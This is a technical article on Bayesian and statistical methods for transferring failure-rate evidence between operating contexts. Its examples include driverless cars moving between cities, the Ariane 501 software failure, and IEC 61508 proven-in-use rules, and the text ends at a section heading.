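# Carrying failure rates from a known operating context to a new one: Bayesian methods and their assumptions

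## What a failure rate is and why it belongs to a context

A driverless car has covered several million miles in City A without a fatal crash, and its operator wants to open a service in City B. The car and its software will be the same, but the junctions, weather and habits of other drivers will differ. A safety assessor or regulator has to estimate how often the car will be in a fatal crash in City B, using evidence that comes almost entirely from City A.

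Reliability engineers meet the same problem with reactor protection systems, railway signalling and, more recently, software that learns from data. Many of their methods are Bayesian. The assessor expresses uncertainty about the failure rate as a probability distribution and revises that distribution as operating experience comes in. The methods differ in how they use experience from one context as evidence about another, and in what the assessor has to justify before using it that way.

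### Demands, miles and profiles

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails per unit of use, and the unit depends on the system. Protection software in a nuclear plant has to shut the plant down when it enters a dangerous state. Each such occasion is a demand, and engineers state the software's reliability as a probability of failure per demand, or pfd. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original requirement at the British reactor Sizewell B was a pfd no worse than 10^-4. A car drives continuously, so analysts count miles and use a probability of failure per mile, or pfm. For equipment that runs around the clock, they use hours.

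A failure rate also depends on what the assessor counts as a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for whichever event is of interest, a fatality in one calculation and a crash in another. Waymo's robotaxis have been in fatal crashes in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas without appearing to be at fault, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). These crashes are failures if the assessor counts every fatal crash involving the car, but may not be if the assessor counts only crashes the car caused.

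A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will come up in operation. Bishop and colleagues give this uncertainty as the reason probability applies to software failures, in answer to some software engineers who used to object that it didn't. The failure rate therefore depends on how often the triggering circumstances arise, which can differ between contexts. Suppose a car's software mishandles only one rare situation, such as a cyclist riding the wrong way out of an underpass, and does so every time. If the situation arises once in 100 million miles in City A and once in 10 million in City B, the same software has a failure rate ten times higher in City B.

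The operational profile is the frequency with which each type of demand or condition occurs. It differs from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which an automated system's makers intend it to operate and to which their safety claim applies. Freeways, for example, were outside the ODD of Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, so the record from those years contains no evidence about freeway driving. Because an ODD doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, two cities can be within the same ODD and still have very different profiles.

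*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses "context" to mean the system together with the conditions it operates in. A software update, a new city or a new season changes the context. Here the system mostly stays fixed while the conditions change. The evidence was collected in the source context, A, and the claim is about the target context, B. X_A and X_B are the unknown failure rates in A and B.

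Published crash data give an idea of how much crash rates can vary between cities. Waymo reports its driverless mileage through June 2026 for five areas, along with the number of crashes with any reported injury per million miles. It compares these rates with those of human drivers, which are weighted towards the districts where its cars drive and corrected for unreported crashes.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
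|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The rate for self-driving cars varies less between cities and does not rise and fall with the human rate. In San Francisco, self-driving cars have a tenth of the human rate. Applying that ratio to Los Angeles would have given a forecast of about 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, but the observed rate was 0.86. Part of the gap may come from the human benchmark, since under-reporting seems to differ from place to place, but a city that is easy for human drivers is evidently not equally easy for self-driving cars.

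### What a failure-free record supports

Analysts need a model of how failures occur before they can base a claim on a record. They usually use the Bernoulli model, which assumes that every demand (or mile) has the same probability of failure and that outcomes are independent. Zhao and colleagues adopt it for cars but concede that it may not strictly hold, partly because manufacturers keep updating their vehicles during road testing. They argue that simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that stops the car, might keep the overall rate roughly steady while the learned parts change. When the car moves to another country, they keep the model but give each country its own unknown rate.

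Under the Bernoulli model a system with pfd q survives N demands with probability (1−q)^N. Suppose the requirement is a pfd of 10^-3. A system exactly at that limit would get through a long enough test only rarely, and the assessor chooses how rarely by fixing a small number α and solving

(1−q)^N = α, which gives N = ln α / ln(1−q).

With q = 10^-3 and α = 0.01, the test requires about 4,600 failure-free demands. A system whose failure probability is q or higher would have at most a 1% chance of passing, and statisticians say that a pass supports the claim with 99% confidence. For small q, N is close to 4.6/q at 99% confidence and 3/q at 95%, so supporting a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many failure-free demands.

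Bishop and colleagues work through the same case under two assumptions. The testers must recognise every failure when it happens, and they must draw test demands with the same probabilities as in real operation. The second assumption ties the result to a context, so 4,600 successes under A's profile bound X_A, but they bound X_B only if the assessor has some further reason to connect the two.

### Prior, posterior and two meanings of confidence

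Bayesian inference takes into account what the assessor knew before the test, which the failure-free rule leaves out. The assessor first states a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown pfd X that reflects the design, the verification work and experience with similar systems. If the system then fails k times in n demands, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density at each possible value x by x^k (1−x)^(n−k), which is proportional to the probability of k failures in n demands if x were the true pfd. Rescaling the result so that it integrates to one gives the posterior. The posterior probability that X lies below a required bound p is the Bayesian confidence in that bound.

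The beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. Its density is proportional to x^(a−1) (1−x)^(b−1), so multiplying by the likelihood only changes the exponents, and a prior Beta(a, b) becomes a posterior Beta(a+k, b+n−k). The parameters a and b behave roughly like counts of failures and successes that the assessor has already seen.

If the bound is 10^-3 and the prior is Beta(1, 1000), whose mean is just under that bound, the Bayesian confidence before any testing is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. After 2,000 demands without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 3000) and the confidence is 1 − 0.999^3000, or 95%. With one failure in those 2,000 demands, the posterior would be Beta(2, 2999) and the confidence only 80%.

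This result depends a good deal on the prior. A second assessor might start from Beta(1, 1), which spreads belief evenly over every pfd from 0 to 1 and so gives the bound an initial one-in-a-thousand chance of holding. The same 2,000 successes would raise that assessor's confidence in the bound to 86%. Zhao and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a danger. An engineer who picks a distribution for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, and a record with few or no failures may be too weak to correct them.

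Bayesian confidence and the classical confidence of the failure-free rule are often numerically close, but they mean different things. With the even prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give 99% Bayesian confidence in a pfd below 10^-3, while the classical rule requires 4,603. Classical confidence of 99% means that a system that misses the bound would pass the test no more than 1% of the time. Bayesian confidence is the probability that this particular system meets the bound, given the record and the prior.

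Classical confidence and the probability that a design is good can differ widely when good designs are rare. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 designs have a pfd just above 10^-3 and the other 100 never fail. If all of them take the 99% test, about 99 of the bad designs will pass by luck, along with all 100 good ones. A design that has passed therefore has a probability of about one half of being good, even though its classical confidence is 99%.

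### The price of starting again in B

An assessor who sets aside everything learned in A can use the failure-free rule to calculate how much new evidence is needed. The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match human drivers. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Putting q = 1.09 × 10^-8 and α = 0.05 (95% confidence) into the rule gives 275 million miles without a fatality, which a fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive. This is a minimum because it assumes that no fatalities occur. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive some 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. The 95% is a classical confidence level,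 and Kalra and Paddock note that it is not a probability about the true rate.

Two papers from the early 1990s had already made the report's argument for aerospace. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, complained that the journal version of the report cites neither. In the same exchange, the vehicle-safety researcher Phil Koopman called the calculation dated because later work has explored the limits of such calculations at length.

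In 2016 Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By June 2026 Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That total is close to the RAND figure, but it does not meet the RAND condition because the miles come from several cities and many software releases, and the record includes fatal crashes. Waymo considers the mileage too small for a separate statistical test of fatalities. It has not reached 100 million miles in any single area, and it starts with none in a new one.

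This problem is worse for rarer failures. In the RAND data, human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same rule requires only about 3.9 million miles. That is roughly consistent with Waymo's experience in Atlanta, where it reported a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles. An operator can therefore build a local case on injuries fairly soon, but not on deaths, which a regulator will ask about first.

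Early local data can also mislead. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) estimated how often driverless Waymo cars were in crashes serious enough to report to the police. For 2021 to 2024, the rates per million miles were 1.1 in Phoenix, 1.16 in Los Angeles, 1.56 in San Francisco and 3.6 in Austin, the newest of the four. The Austin figure rested on two crashes. Eighteen months later, Austin had the lowest injury-crash rate of Waymo's five areas. The two results use different measures, so they do not contradict each other, but Austin's first few hundred thousand miles gave very little evidence to judge it by. Teoh and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, since their favourable overall result may not hold in places where Waymo has yet to deploy.

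### Reuse, discard or count in part

The assessor in City B can treat every mile from City A as if the car had driven it in City B. With the wrong-way cyclist of the earlier example, the resulting claim would be too optimistic by a factor of ten, and the calculation would not reveal the error. Discarding the record avoids that error, but the RAND arithmetic then has to be satisfied with miles from City B alone. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that current practice tends towards one extreme or the other, even though safety standards such as IEC 61508 provide for "proven in use" arguments from past operation. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a 2021 talk, Strigini considered a car that has just received an upgrade meant to make it safer. Treating it as a car with no experience seemed crazy to him, but he also asked how much the earlier driving proves.

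A third option is to count part of the old evidence, under assumptions that the assessor states and defends. Three families of methods do this. Reweighting methods estimate how often the system fails on each type of demand in A, then average those rates using B's demand profile as the weights. Other methods turn the record from A into a prior for X_B, either by discounting it or by using a hierarchical model that treats A and B as members of one population of contexts. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the assessor's probability that B is no worse than A, and gives the lowest confidence obtainable from any prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

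## What must be the same in both contexts

An assessor who wants to apply City A's record to City B first has to find out where a difference between the cities could enter the failure rate. It helps to sort demands into types that do not overlap and that together cover everything the system meets. If t_i is the share of demands belonging to type i, and q_i is the probability that the system fails on a demand of that type, then

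pfd = Σ t_i q_i = t_1 q_1 + t_2 q_2 + … + t_n q_n.

The shares t_i make up the operational profile and add up to one. The conditional failure rates q_i measure how often the system fails on each type. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses this sum for nuclear protection software, where each type is a plant incident that should trigger a shutdown.

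Here is an example with invented figures. A demand is a pedestrian stepping out in front of a driverless car, and a failure is the car not stopping in time.

| Type of demand | Share in City A, t_i | Conditional failure rate, q_i | Contribution, t_i q_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.80 | 1 × 10^-5 | 0.8 × 10^-5 |
| Dry darkness | 0.15 | 4 × 10^-5 | 0.6 × 10^-5 |
| Rain, day or night | 0.05 | 12 × 10^-5 | 0.6 × 10^-5 |
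| All demands | 1.00 | | 2.0 × 10^-5 |

Suppose the requirement is a pfd no higher than 3 × 10^-5, which the car meets in City A. The assessor can calculate the pfd in City B from the same table if five assumptions hold: the car is the same, each q_i is the same, the assessor knows the share of each type of demand in City B, City B has no types of demand that City A lacked, and failures are equally likely to be detected in both cities.

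### The five assumptions

Suppose the cars in City B carry a cheaper camera, which raises the failure rate in dry darkness from 4 × 10^-5 to 20 × 10^-5. The pfd rises to 4.4 × 10^-5 and misses the requirement, although the two cities are exactly alike. To show that the system is the same, an operator needs records that tie each hour or mile of operation to specific hardware and software versions. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), an industry group's guidance on the safety standard IEC 61508, requires users to have, among other things, firmware revision records and evidence of the manufacturer's configuration systems.

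An identical car can still fail more often on the same type of demand. If rain in City B is heavier, so that q_i for rain triples to 36 × 10^-5, the pfd becomes 3.2 × 10^-5 and again misses the requirement. Tests in City B's rain would be the most direct evidence against such an increase. About 8,300 failure-free demands in that rain would exclude a rate of 36 × 10^-5 with 95% confidence, whereas supporting the overall requirement without prior evidence would take about 100,000. The assessor can also measure and compare what makes rain difficult for the car in each city, such as its intensity or the glare from wet roads. The assumption that q_i stays the same is harder to defend for components that learned their behaviour from data, because their errors may depend on details of the input that the demand types do not distinguish.

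The profile matters because the q_i differ. Moving a share δ of all demands from type j to type i changes the pfd by δ(q_i − q_j). Suppose the assessor assumes that 5% of demands in City B occur in rain, as in City A, but the true figure is 25% and dry daylight accounts for only 60%. City B's pfd is then 4.2 × 10^-5. The operational design domain does not give the shares, so the assessor has to estimate them from City B's weather records, traffic counts or logs from cars with human drivers. These sources cover common conditions well but rare ones poorly, so the assessor may know the profile only roughly and have to compute a bound that allows for the error.

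A new type of demand can raise the pfd more than a shift among old types. If it snows in City B but never in City A, and 1% of demands occur in snow with a failure rate of 0.01, the pfd is 12 × 10^-5, six times the forecast. City A's record cannot be used to estimate that 0.01. An assessor who knows only that a probability cannot exceed one has to allow for the possibility that every demand of the new type fails, which would add the type's whole share of demands to the pfd. The margin in this example is 10^-5, so the claim would hold only if snow made up no more than about one demand in 100,000. The assessor therefore needs a list of what can happen in City B, checked against the range of conditions that the car met in City A or in tests. A condition can also exist in City A but be missing from its record. If it arises once in a million demands, a record of 100,000 demands has a 90% chance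 of containing no instance of it.

Finally, suppose the recording system behind the q_i in the table misses half of all failures. The true pfd in City A is then 4.0 × 10^-5. With the same car, profile and recorder in City B, the assessor will again record about 2.0 × 10^-5, and the transfer will appear to have worked. If detection is equally good in both cities, the assessor can carry over the rate of *recorded* failures, but a claim about the true rate also requires nearly complete detection or a known fraction missed. If the recorder in City B caught only a quarter of failures, City B would look twice as safe as City A when it was no safer. An operator can check a sample of the log against an independent source, such as police or insurance reports. Detection is easier in tests of reactor protection software because, as Bishop and Povyakalo point out, every simulated incident should end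 in a shutdown.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. One part of it aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the function, but the engineers kept it so that the rocket would share software with its predecessor. The inquiry board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

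The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get near that limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the number exceeded the limit. The processor then shut down, as its specification required after any software exception. The back-up unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer processed diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

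In the sum, a horizontal velocity beyond the software's limit was a type of demand with a share of zero on Ariane 4 and a conditional failure rate of one. It occurred on a normal flight of Ariane 5. The assessor could not have learned about it from further successes on Ariane 4, however many there were.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that they had used trajectory data to check this. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so tests of the unit did not include it. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the real unit. A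 ground test with signals simulated from the predicted trajectory would have exposed the fault. The board wanted suppliers of all mission-critical devices to declare the restrictions on the devices' use, which would have allowed someone to compare the software's limit with the new trajectory.

### Changes in frequency and changes in behaviour

Whether Ariane 5 brought a new type of demand depends on how the assessor defines the types. If the type is "the first 40 seconds of flight", Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 both had it, and its failure rate rose from about zero to one. If the type is "horizontal velocity above the limit", its failure rate was always one, and its share of demands rose from zero. The assessor has to define the types before comparing two contexts, and the definitions determine what the comparison can show.

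For any given list of types, the difference between the contexts splits into two parts:

pfd_B − pfd_A = Σ (t_i^B − t_i^A) q_i^A + Σ t_i^B (q_i^B − q_i^A).

The sum containing t_i^B − t_i^A is the effect of conditions occurring more or less often. The sum containing q_i^B − q_i^A is the effect of the system performing differently within a condition. Suppose rain in City B has both the 25% share and the failure rate of 36 × 10^-5 described earlier. City B's pfd is then 10.2 × 10^-5, which is 8.2 × 10^-5 higher than City A's. More frequent rain accounts for 2.2 × 10^-5 of the increase, which an assessor would find by comparing the number of rainy days in the two cities. That comparison would miss the other 6.0 × 10^-5, which comes from worse performance in rain.

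The larger part is easy to miss because "rain" covers many conditions, and its q_i is an average over them. Suppose the car fails at a rate of 4 × 10^-5 in light rain and 44 × 10^-5 in heavy rain, in either city. If a fifth of rain demands in City A occur in heavy rain, the average is 12 × 10^-5. If four-fifths do in City B, it is 36 × 10^-5. The conditional failure rate is three times as high in City B, even though the car and its response to any particular rainstorm are the same in both cities.

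Splitting rain into light and heavy would turn this hidden change in q_i into a visible change in t_i, but it would leave less evidence for each type of rain. Heavy rain accounts for only 1% of demands in City A, so a record of 100,000 demands contains about 1,000 in heavy rain. At a failure rate of 44 × 10^-5, there is a 64% chance that none of those 1,000 results in a failure, in which case the assessor would have little sign that heavy rain was the problem.

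There is also no natural point at which to stop dividing scenarios into narrower types. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define a car's failure rate over fully specified scenarios, each of which either causes a failure or does not. At that level of detail, every conditional failure rate is zero or one and cannot change for a fixed system, so any difference in failure rate between cities comes from their profiles. But nobody can measure how often each of an endless number of scenarios occurs. The types must be broad enough to count in City B and narrow enough that their failure rates stay the same in both cities. Judging whether they are requires engineering knowledge of the system.

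### When the old context is the harder one

If A and B are not alike, the assessor may still be able to show that A is more demanding. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, work this out for stress testing, where A is a test environment and B is the environment in which a control system will operate. The testers take two precautions. They keep the mix of demands *within* each type the same as in B, which keeps every q_i the same. They then give larger shares to the types that the system is more likely to fail on, because of known limits of its hardware. As a result,

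pfd_B = Σ t_i^B q_i ≤ Σ t_i^A q_i = pfd_A.

To see why, choose a number c such that every type with a larger share in A has a q_i of at least c, and every type with a smaller share has a q_i of at most c. Both profiles add up to one, so subtracting c from each q_i makes no difference to the gap between the two failure rates:

pfd_A − pfd_B = Σ (t_i^A − t_i^B)(q_i − c).

Neither bracket is negative for a type with a larger share in A, and neither is positive for a type with a smaller share, so no term in the sum is negative and pfd_A is at least as high as pfd_B. The testers need to know only which types belong above the dividing line, not any of the q_i. The inequality then holds whatever the true failure rate in A is.

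Suppose City B has 60% of demands in dry daylight, 15% in dry darkness and 25% in rain, giving the car a pfd of 4.2 × 10^-5. A test programme with shares of 30%, 20% and 50% has a pfd of 7.1 × 10^-5, so success in the tests is conservative evidence for City B. A programme with 40% daylight, 60% darkness and no rain has a pfd of only 2.8 × 10^-5. It has four times as much darkness as the city, but it leaves out rain, where the car is more likely to fail.

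Salako and colleagues still doubt the inequality for two reasons: the testers might pick the wrong types, and a defect in the software that generates the tests might change the mix within a type and so change the q_i. They therefore treat the inequality as true with probability φ, somewhat less than one. The sum also covers only the types on the testers' list, so it leaves out any demand in B that the testers never thought of.

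Testers usually know less about software faults. Experience with earlier systems may suggest that some types of demand are more prone to design faults *on average*, but the fault in this particular program could affect a different type. The testers can then rank only the expected values of the q_i, so Salako and colleagues replace the inequality with a weaker one, E[pfd_B] ≤ E[pfd_A].

A small example shows how much weaker it is. A program contains one fault, which affects only complex demands or only simple ones and causes failure on one in 1,000 demands of that type. Past experience suggests an 80% chance that the fault affects complex demands and a 20% chance that it affects simple ones. Complex demands make up 70% of the tests in A and 30% of operation in B. The expected pfd is 6.2 × 10^-4 in A and 3.8 × 10^-4 in B, which satisfies the weaker inequality. But if the fault affects simple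 demands, the pfd is 3 × 10^-4 in A and 7 × 10^-4 in B, so there is a 20% chance that the pfd in B is more than twice that in A.

Success in A then raises the expected pfd in B. A fault in complex demands would probably have shown up in the mostly complex tests, so the absence of failures is evidence that the fault affects simple demands instead. After 5,000 failure-free tests, the probability that it does rises from 20% to 65% by Bayes' theorem. The expected pfd falls from 6.2 × 10^-4 to 4.4 × 10^-4 in A but rises from 3.8 × 10^-4 to 5.6 × 10^-4 in B, and B is now probably worse than A. B could not be worse if the testers had known the order of the q_i themselves and given the larger shares to the higher ones.

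Much reuse in industry relies on this looser kind of knowledge. Salako and colleagues give the example of an off-the-shelf industrial controller, developed for non-critical work, that has proved very reliable in A. B will have fewer of the inputs that usually cause problems for such products, and nobody has reported that the controller is especially unreliable elsewhere. They think this justifies confidence that the controller will be at least as reliable in B, though there is a small chance that it will be less reliable, possibly much less.

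### What the standards accept

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL 1 function must have a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 operating hours, and a SIL 4 function less than once in 100 million. The standard lets a user include a component that has not been assessed against it in a safety system if the component is "proven in use". The 61508 Association calls the requirements for this very demanding. Besides the version records, the user needs recorded hours in use, a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, and evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". The phrase "clearly comparable" has to cover stable conditional failure rates, a known profile and the absence of new types of demand.

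Sources differ on how closely the new conditions must match the old. According to Salako and colleagues, the standard requires an identical system under identical conditions of use. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, reports that the part on software requires only "sufficiently similar" use. The controls manufacturer Omron, using clause numbers from the first edition, says the part on hardware requires the same or sufficiently close conditions, with analysis and testing to cover any difference. The standard is stricter about statistical testing. Bishop and Povyakalo list assumptions from it, including the two behind the failure-free rule, that test demands follow the operational profile and that an adequate mechanism detects failures. The requirement for identical conditions is closer to these assumptions than to the wording that Ladkin and Omron report.

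A separate specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016) sets out how existing software may count as proven in use, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions. The main standard is still in its second edition, from 2010. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) judged its annex on statistical evaluation of software to be sparse and sometimes misleading. The IEC has rewritten the annex for a third edition, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026. A draft (IEC, 2025) includes a new section on the conditions that make operating history an effective guide to future use. Publication is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page.

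European railway standards also accept evidence of this kind. Salako and colleagues cite EN 50129:2018 for proven-in-use evidence and EN 50126:2017 for the argument that a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to an old one. Taken literally, global equivalence concerns the whole sum Σ t_i q_i, so a new signalling system could be worse on one type of demand if it made up for this on others. The balance would depend on the profile, so a system equivalent on one line might not be equivalent on another.

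Salako and colleagues suggest that insisting on identical conditions is "too Draconian". They accept that after even a small change the old record is no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict. The record is still relevant, though, and they say small changes rarely cause a drastic loss of reliability. Discarding it does the most harm where the reliability requirement is so strict that direct evidence is always too scarce.

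Ladkin argues for tighter rules using a hypothetical temperature sensor. Its software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which under the failure-free rule is enough to support the SIL 1 limit with 99% confidence. In the plants where it ran, extreme heat and humidity were rare and led to a shutdown, after which the software restarted. An assessor judges the sensor's use in a new plant sufficiently similar, but there the same extremes last for a few hours every day, still within the sensor's specification. The maker has also had to replace some discontinued chips with a compatible model that is more sensitive to the environment. The new chips report several errors at once, the error log fills up because nothing restarts the software, and the sensor fails about once a fortnight, some 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

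Four of the five assumptions fail in this story. The hardware has changed, extreme conditions are more frequent, the sensor is more likely to fail in them without a restart, and the component that breaks is the one that records errors. Ladkin concludes that a statistical claim needs an identical distribution of inputs and perfect detection of failures. In his story, following that rule loses the maker a sale. The maker repairs the software and collects another half a million failure-free hours in the new environment, but a customer who needs SIL 2 would have to wait years for enough data. The customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer records and has qualified its software by following the standard's development procedures.

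Neither side offers data on how often a change of context invalidates a good record. Ladkin's sensor is fictional, Ariane 501 is a single case, and Salako and colleagues give no figure for "rarely". The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of the old hours. Ladkin's conditions are right for the failure-free rule, which counts every hour in A as if it were an hour in B. A method that gives the old hours less weight can tolerate some difference between the contexts if the assessor can justify the weight. Salako and colleagues concede that quantifying the loss of relevance is the hard part.

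## Recomputing a failure rate for a different mix of conditions

When two contexts differ only in how often each type of demand occurs, an assessor can calculate how much less relevant the old record is to the new context. City B's failure rate is the sum Σ t_i q_i, calculated with City B's shares of each type of demand. City A's record does not give the conditional failure rates exactly, because it contains only counts of demands and failures, with the fewest demands for conditions that were rare in City A. The calculation for City B therefore has to allow for every failure rate that those few demands cannot rule out.

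### A bound for tests with the wrong mix

Engineers who test reactor protection software can only estimate how often each type of incident will occur in the plant. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore derived a bound that allows the mix in testing to differ from the mix in use. Let p_i be the share of type i in use, p̂_i its share in testing and n_i its number of tests, so n_i = N p̂_i for N tests in total. They assume that the software passed every test and that its conditional failure rates q_i are unknown but the same in testing and in use.

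The probability of passing every test is the product of the terms (1−q_i)^(n_i). As in the failure-free rule, the assessor rejects any combination of q_i that makes this probability lower than α. The bound is the highest pfd among the combinations that remain. Because 1−q is never more than e^(−q), every remaining combination satisfies

Σ n_i q_i ≤ ln(1/α).

The left side is the number of failures that the tests would produce on average. At 95% confidence ln(1/α) is about 3, so the assessor can exclude any combination of rates that would have produced more than three failures on average. Writing each term of the pfd as (p_i/n_i) × n_i q_i then gives

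pfd = Σ p_i q_i ≤ max(p_i/n_i) · ln(1/α).

In the worst case, all three expected failures come from a single type, k, the one with the most use relative to its number of tests.

If the two mixes match, p_i/n_i equals 1/N for every type and the result is the failure-free rule again. If they don't match, the bound is higher by a scale factor

S = p_k/p̂_k,

the largest ratio of a type's share in use to its share in testing. S is the same at every confidence level. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret N/S as the number of tests that are still relevant. Every test of type k counts, and the assessor keeps only as many tests of the other types as fit the new mix. Keith Miller and colleagues had suggested discarding surplus tests in this way in 1992, but without a formal justification.

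Suppose the driverless car of the earlier example has faced 100,000 demands in City A without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10^-5 on its pfd. Rain accounts for 5% of demands in City A and 25% in City B, so S is 5 and the record is equivalent to 20,000 demands in City B's mix. That total includes all 5,000 demands in rain, 12,000 of the 80,000 in dry daylight and 3,000 of the 15,000 in dry darkness. The bound for City B is therefore 15 × 10^-5. The same change of mix only doubled the pfd when the conditional failure rates were known. Here the bound rises fivefold because the record is consistent with a car that fails only in rain.

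The formula does not work for a type with no tests, because p_i/n_i is then infinite. Bishop and Povyakalo's full procedure avoids this by capping every q_i at one, so an untested type such as snow again adds its whole share to the bound. With fewer than three tests of type k at 95% confidence, or fewer than five at 99%, the simple formula is still safe but more pessimistic than necessary.

### Extra tests for an uncertain mix

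Bishop and Povyakalo's worked example has 3,000 failure-free tests of five types. If the mix in use matches the mix in testing, the 95% bound is 0.001. The last column below shows the formula's result if one type's share of use is 10 percentage points higher than its share of testing.

| Type | Tests | Share of tests | Bound if the type gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 0.0023 |
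| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.051 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 0.0012 |

Type 3 is the weak point because only six of the 3,000 tests covered it. Moving 10% of use from type 5 to type 3 raises type 3's share from 0.2% to 10.2%, so S is 51 and the 3,000 tests count as only about 59 under the new mix. An exact calculation gives a bound of 0.040 instead of 0.051, because six tests can't rule out a large q, and e^(−q) is a poor approximation to 1−q when q is large.

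Testers can fix this by running extra tests of the rare type, which Bishop and Povyakalo call padding. To cover an error of Δp in a type's share, they add N × Δp tests of that type, here 300. Type 3 then has 306 tests, and the bound stays at 0.001 even if the type makes up 10.2% of use. But the testers may not know which type's share will grow. If they pad only type 3, the bound rises to 0.0023 in the worst case, a shift towards type 1. Adding 300 tests to every type, or 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever type's share grows.

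Smaller errors in the assumed mix take fewer extra tests to cover. If a system has 50 very rare types of demand, giving each at least five tests adds at most 250 to the 4,600 that a pfd of 10^-3 requires at 99% confidence. But five tests in 4,600 protect the bound only while the type stays below about 0.1% of demands. Testers who know almost nothing about the mix need many more tests. If any of the five types could make up as much as half of use, supporting a pfd of 10^-3 at 95% confidence takes about 1,500 tests of each, or 7,500 in all. With 50 types and the same limit, the total is 75,000.

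Padding suits reactor software because engineers can simulate as many incidents of a given type as they like. A car operator can't make it rain more often in City A. The operator can test in artificial rain on a track, but then has to show that the car fails as often in artificial rain as in real rain.

An average cannot replace the maximum in the formula. In 2013 Ehrenberger proposed a bound that uses Σ p_i²/n_i in place of max(p_i/n_i). This is the average of the ratios p_i/n_i, weighted by the shares in use, so it is too low unless the ratio is the same for every type that occurs. After the shift to type 3, it gives about 0.006, against a true bound of 0.040. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.0021 for it, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).)

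Rescaling a bound was first applied to program code. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, considered a fault that causes failure with probability λ on each run. The probability that it stays hidden for T runs and causes a failure on the next is λ(1−λ)^T, which is less than 1/(eT) for any λ. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have been found already, and one that causes rare failures is unlikely to cause one on the next run. To allow for a new pattern of use, Bishop multiplied the bound for each segment of code by the ratio of its new execution rate to its old one. He then averaged the results, weighting each segment by its length, on the assumption that a fault is equally likely in any line.

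One of Bishop's examples has an initial segment followed by two branches, all of equal length. If 99% of test runs take one branch and operational runs then split evenly, the average bound rises by a factor of 17. If the test runs split evenly, the bound does not rise, however operational runs split. Bishop called such a test profile "fair", but he doubted that testers could achieve one for most real programs, which contain loops and shared subroutines. His method also needs an estimate of the number of faults, while the later bound does not.

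Both methods assume that failure rates within a class stay the same. Bishop conceded that a segment can run as often as before and still fail more often if more of the inputs that reach it trigger the fault. Bishop and Povyakalo's types have the same weakness, as the example of light and heavy rain showed.

### Popov's model of rates and mix

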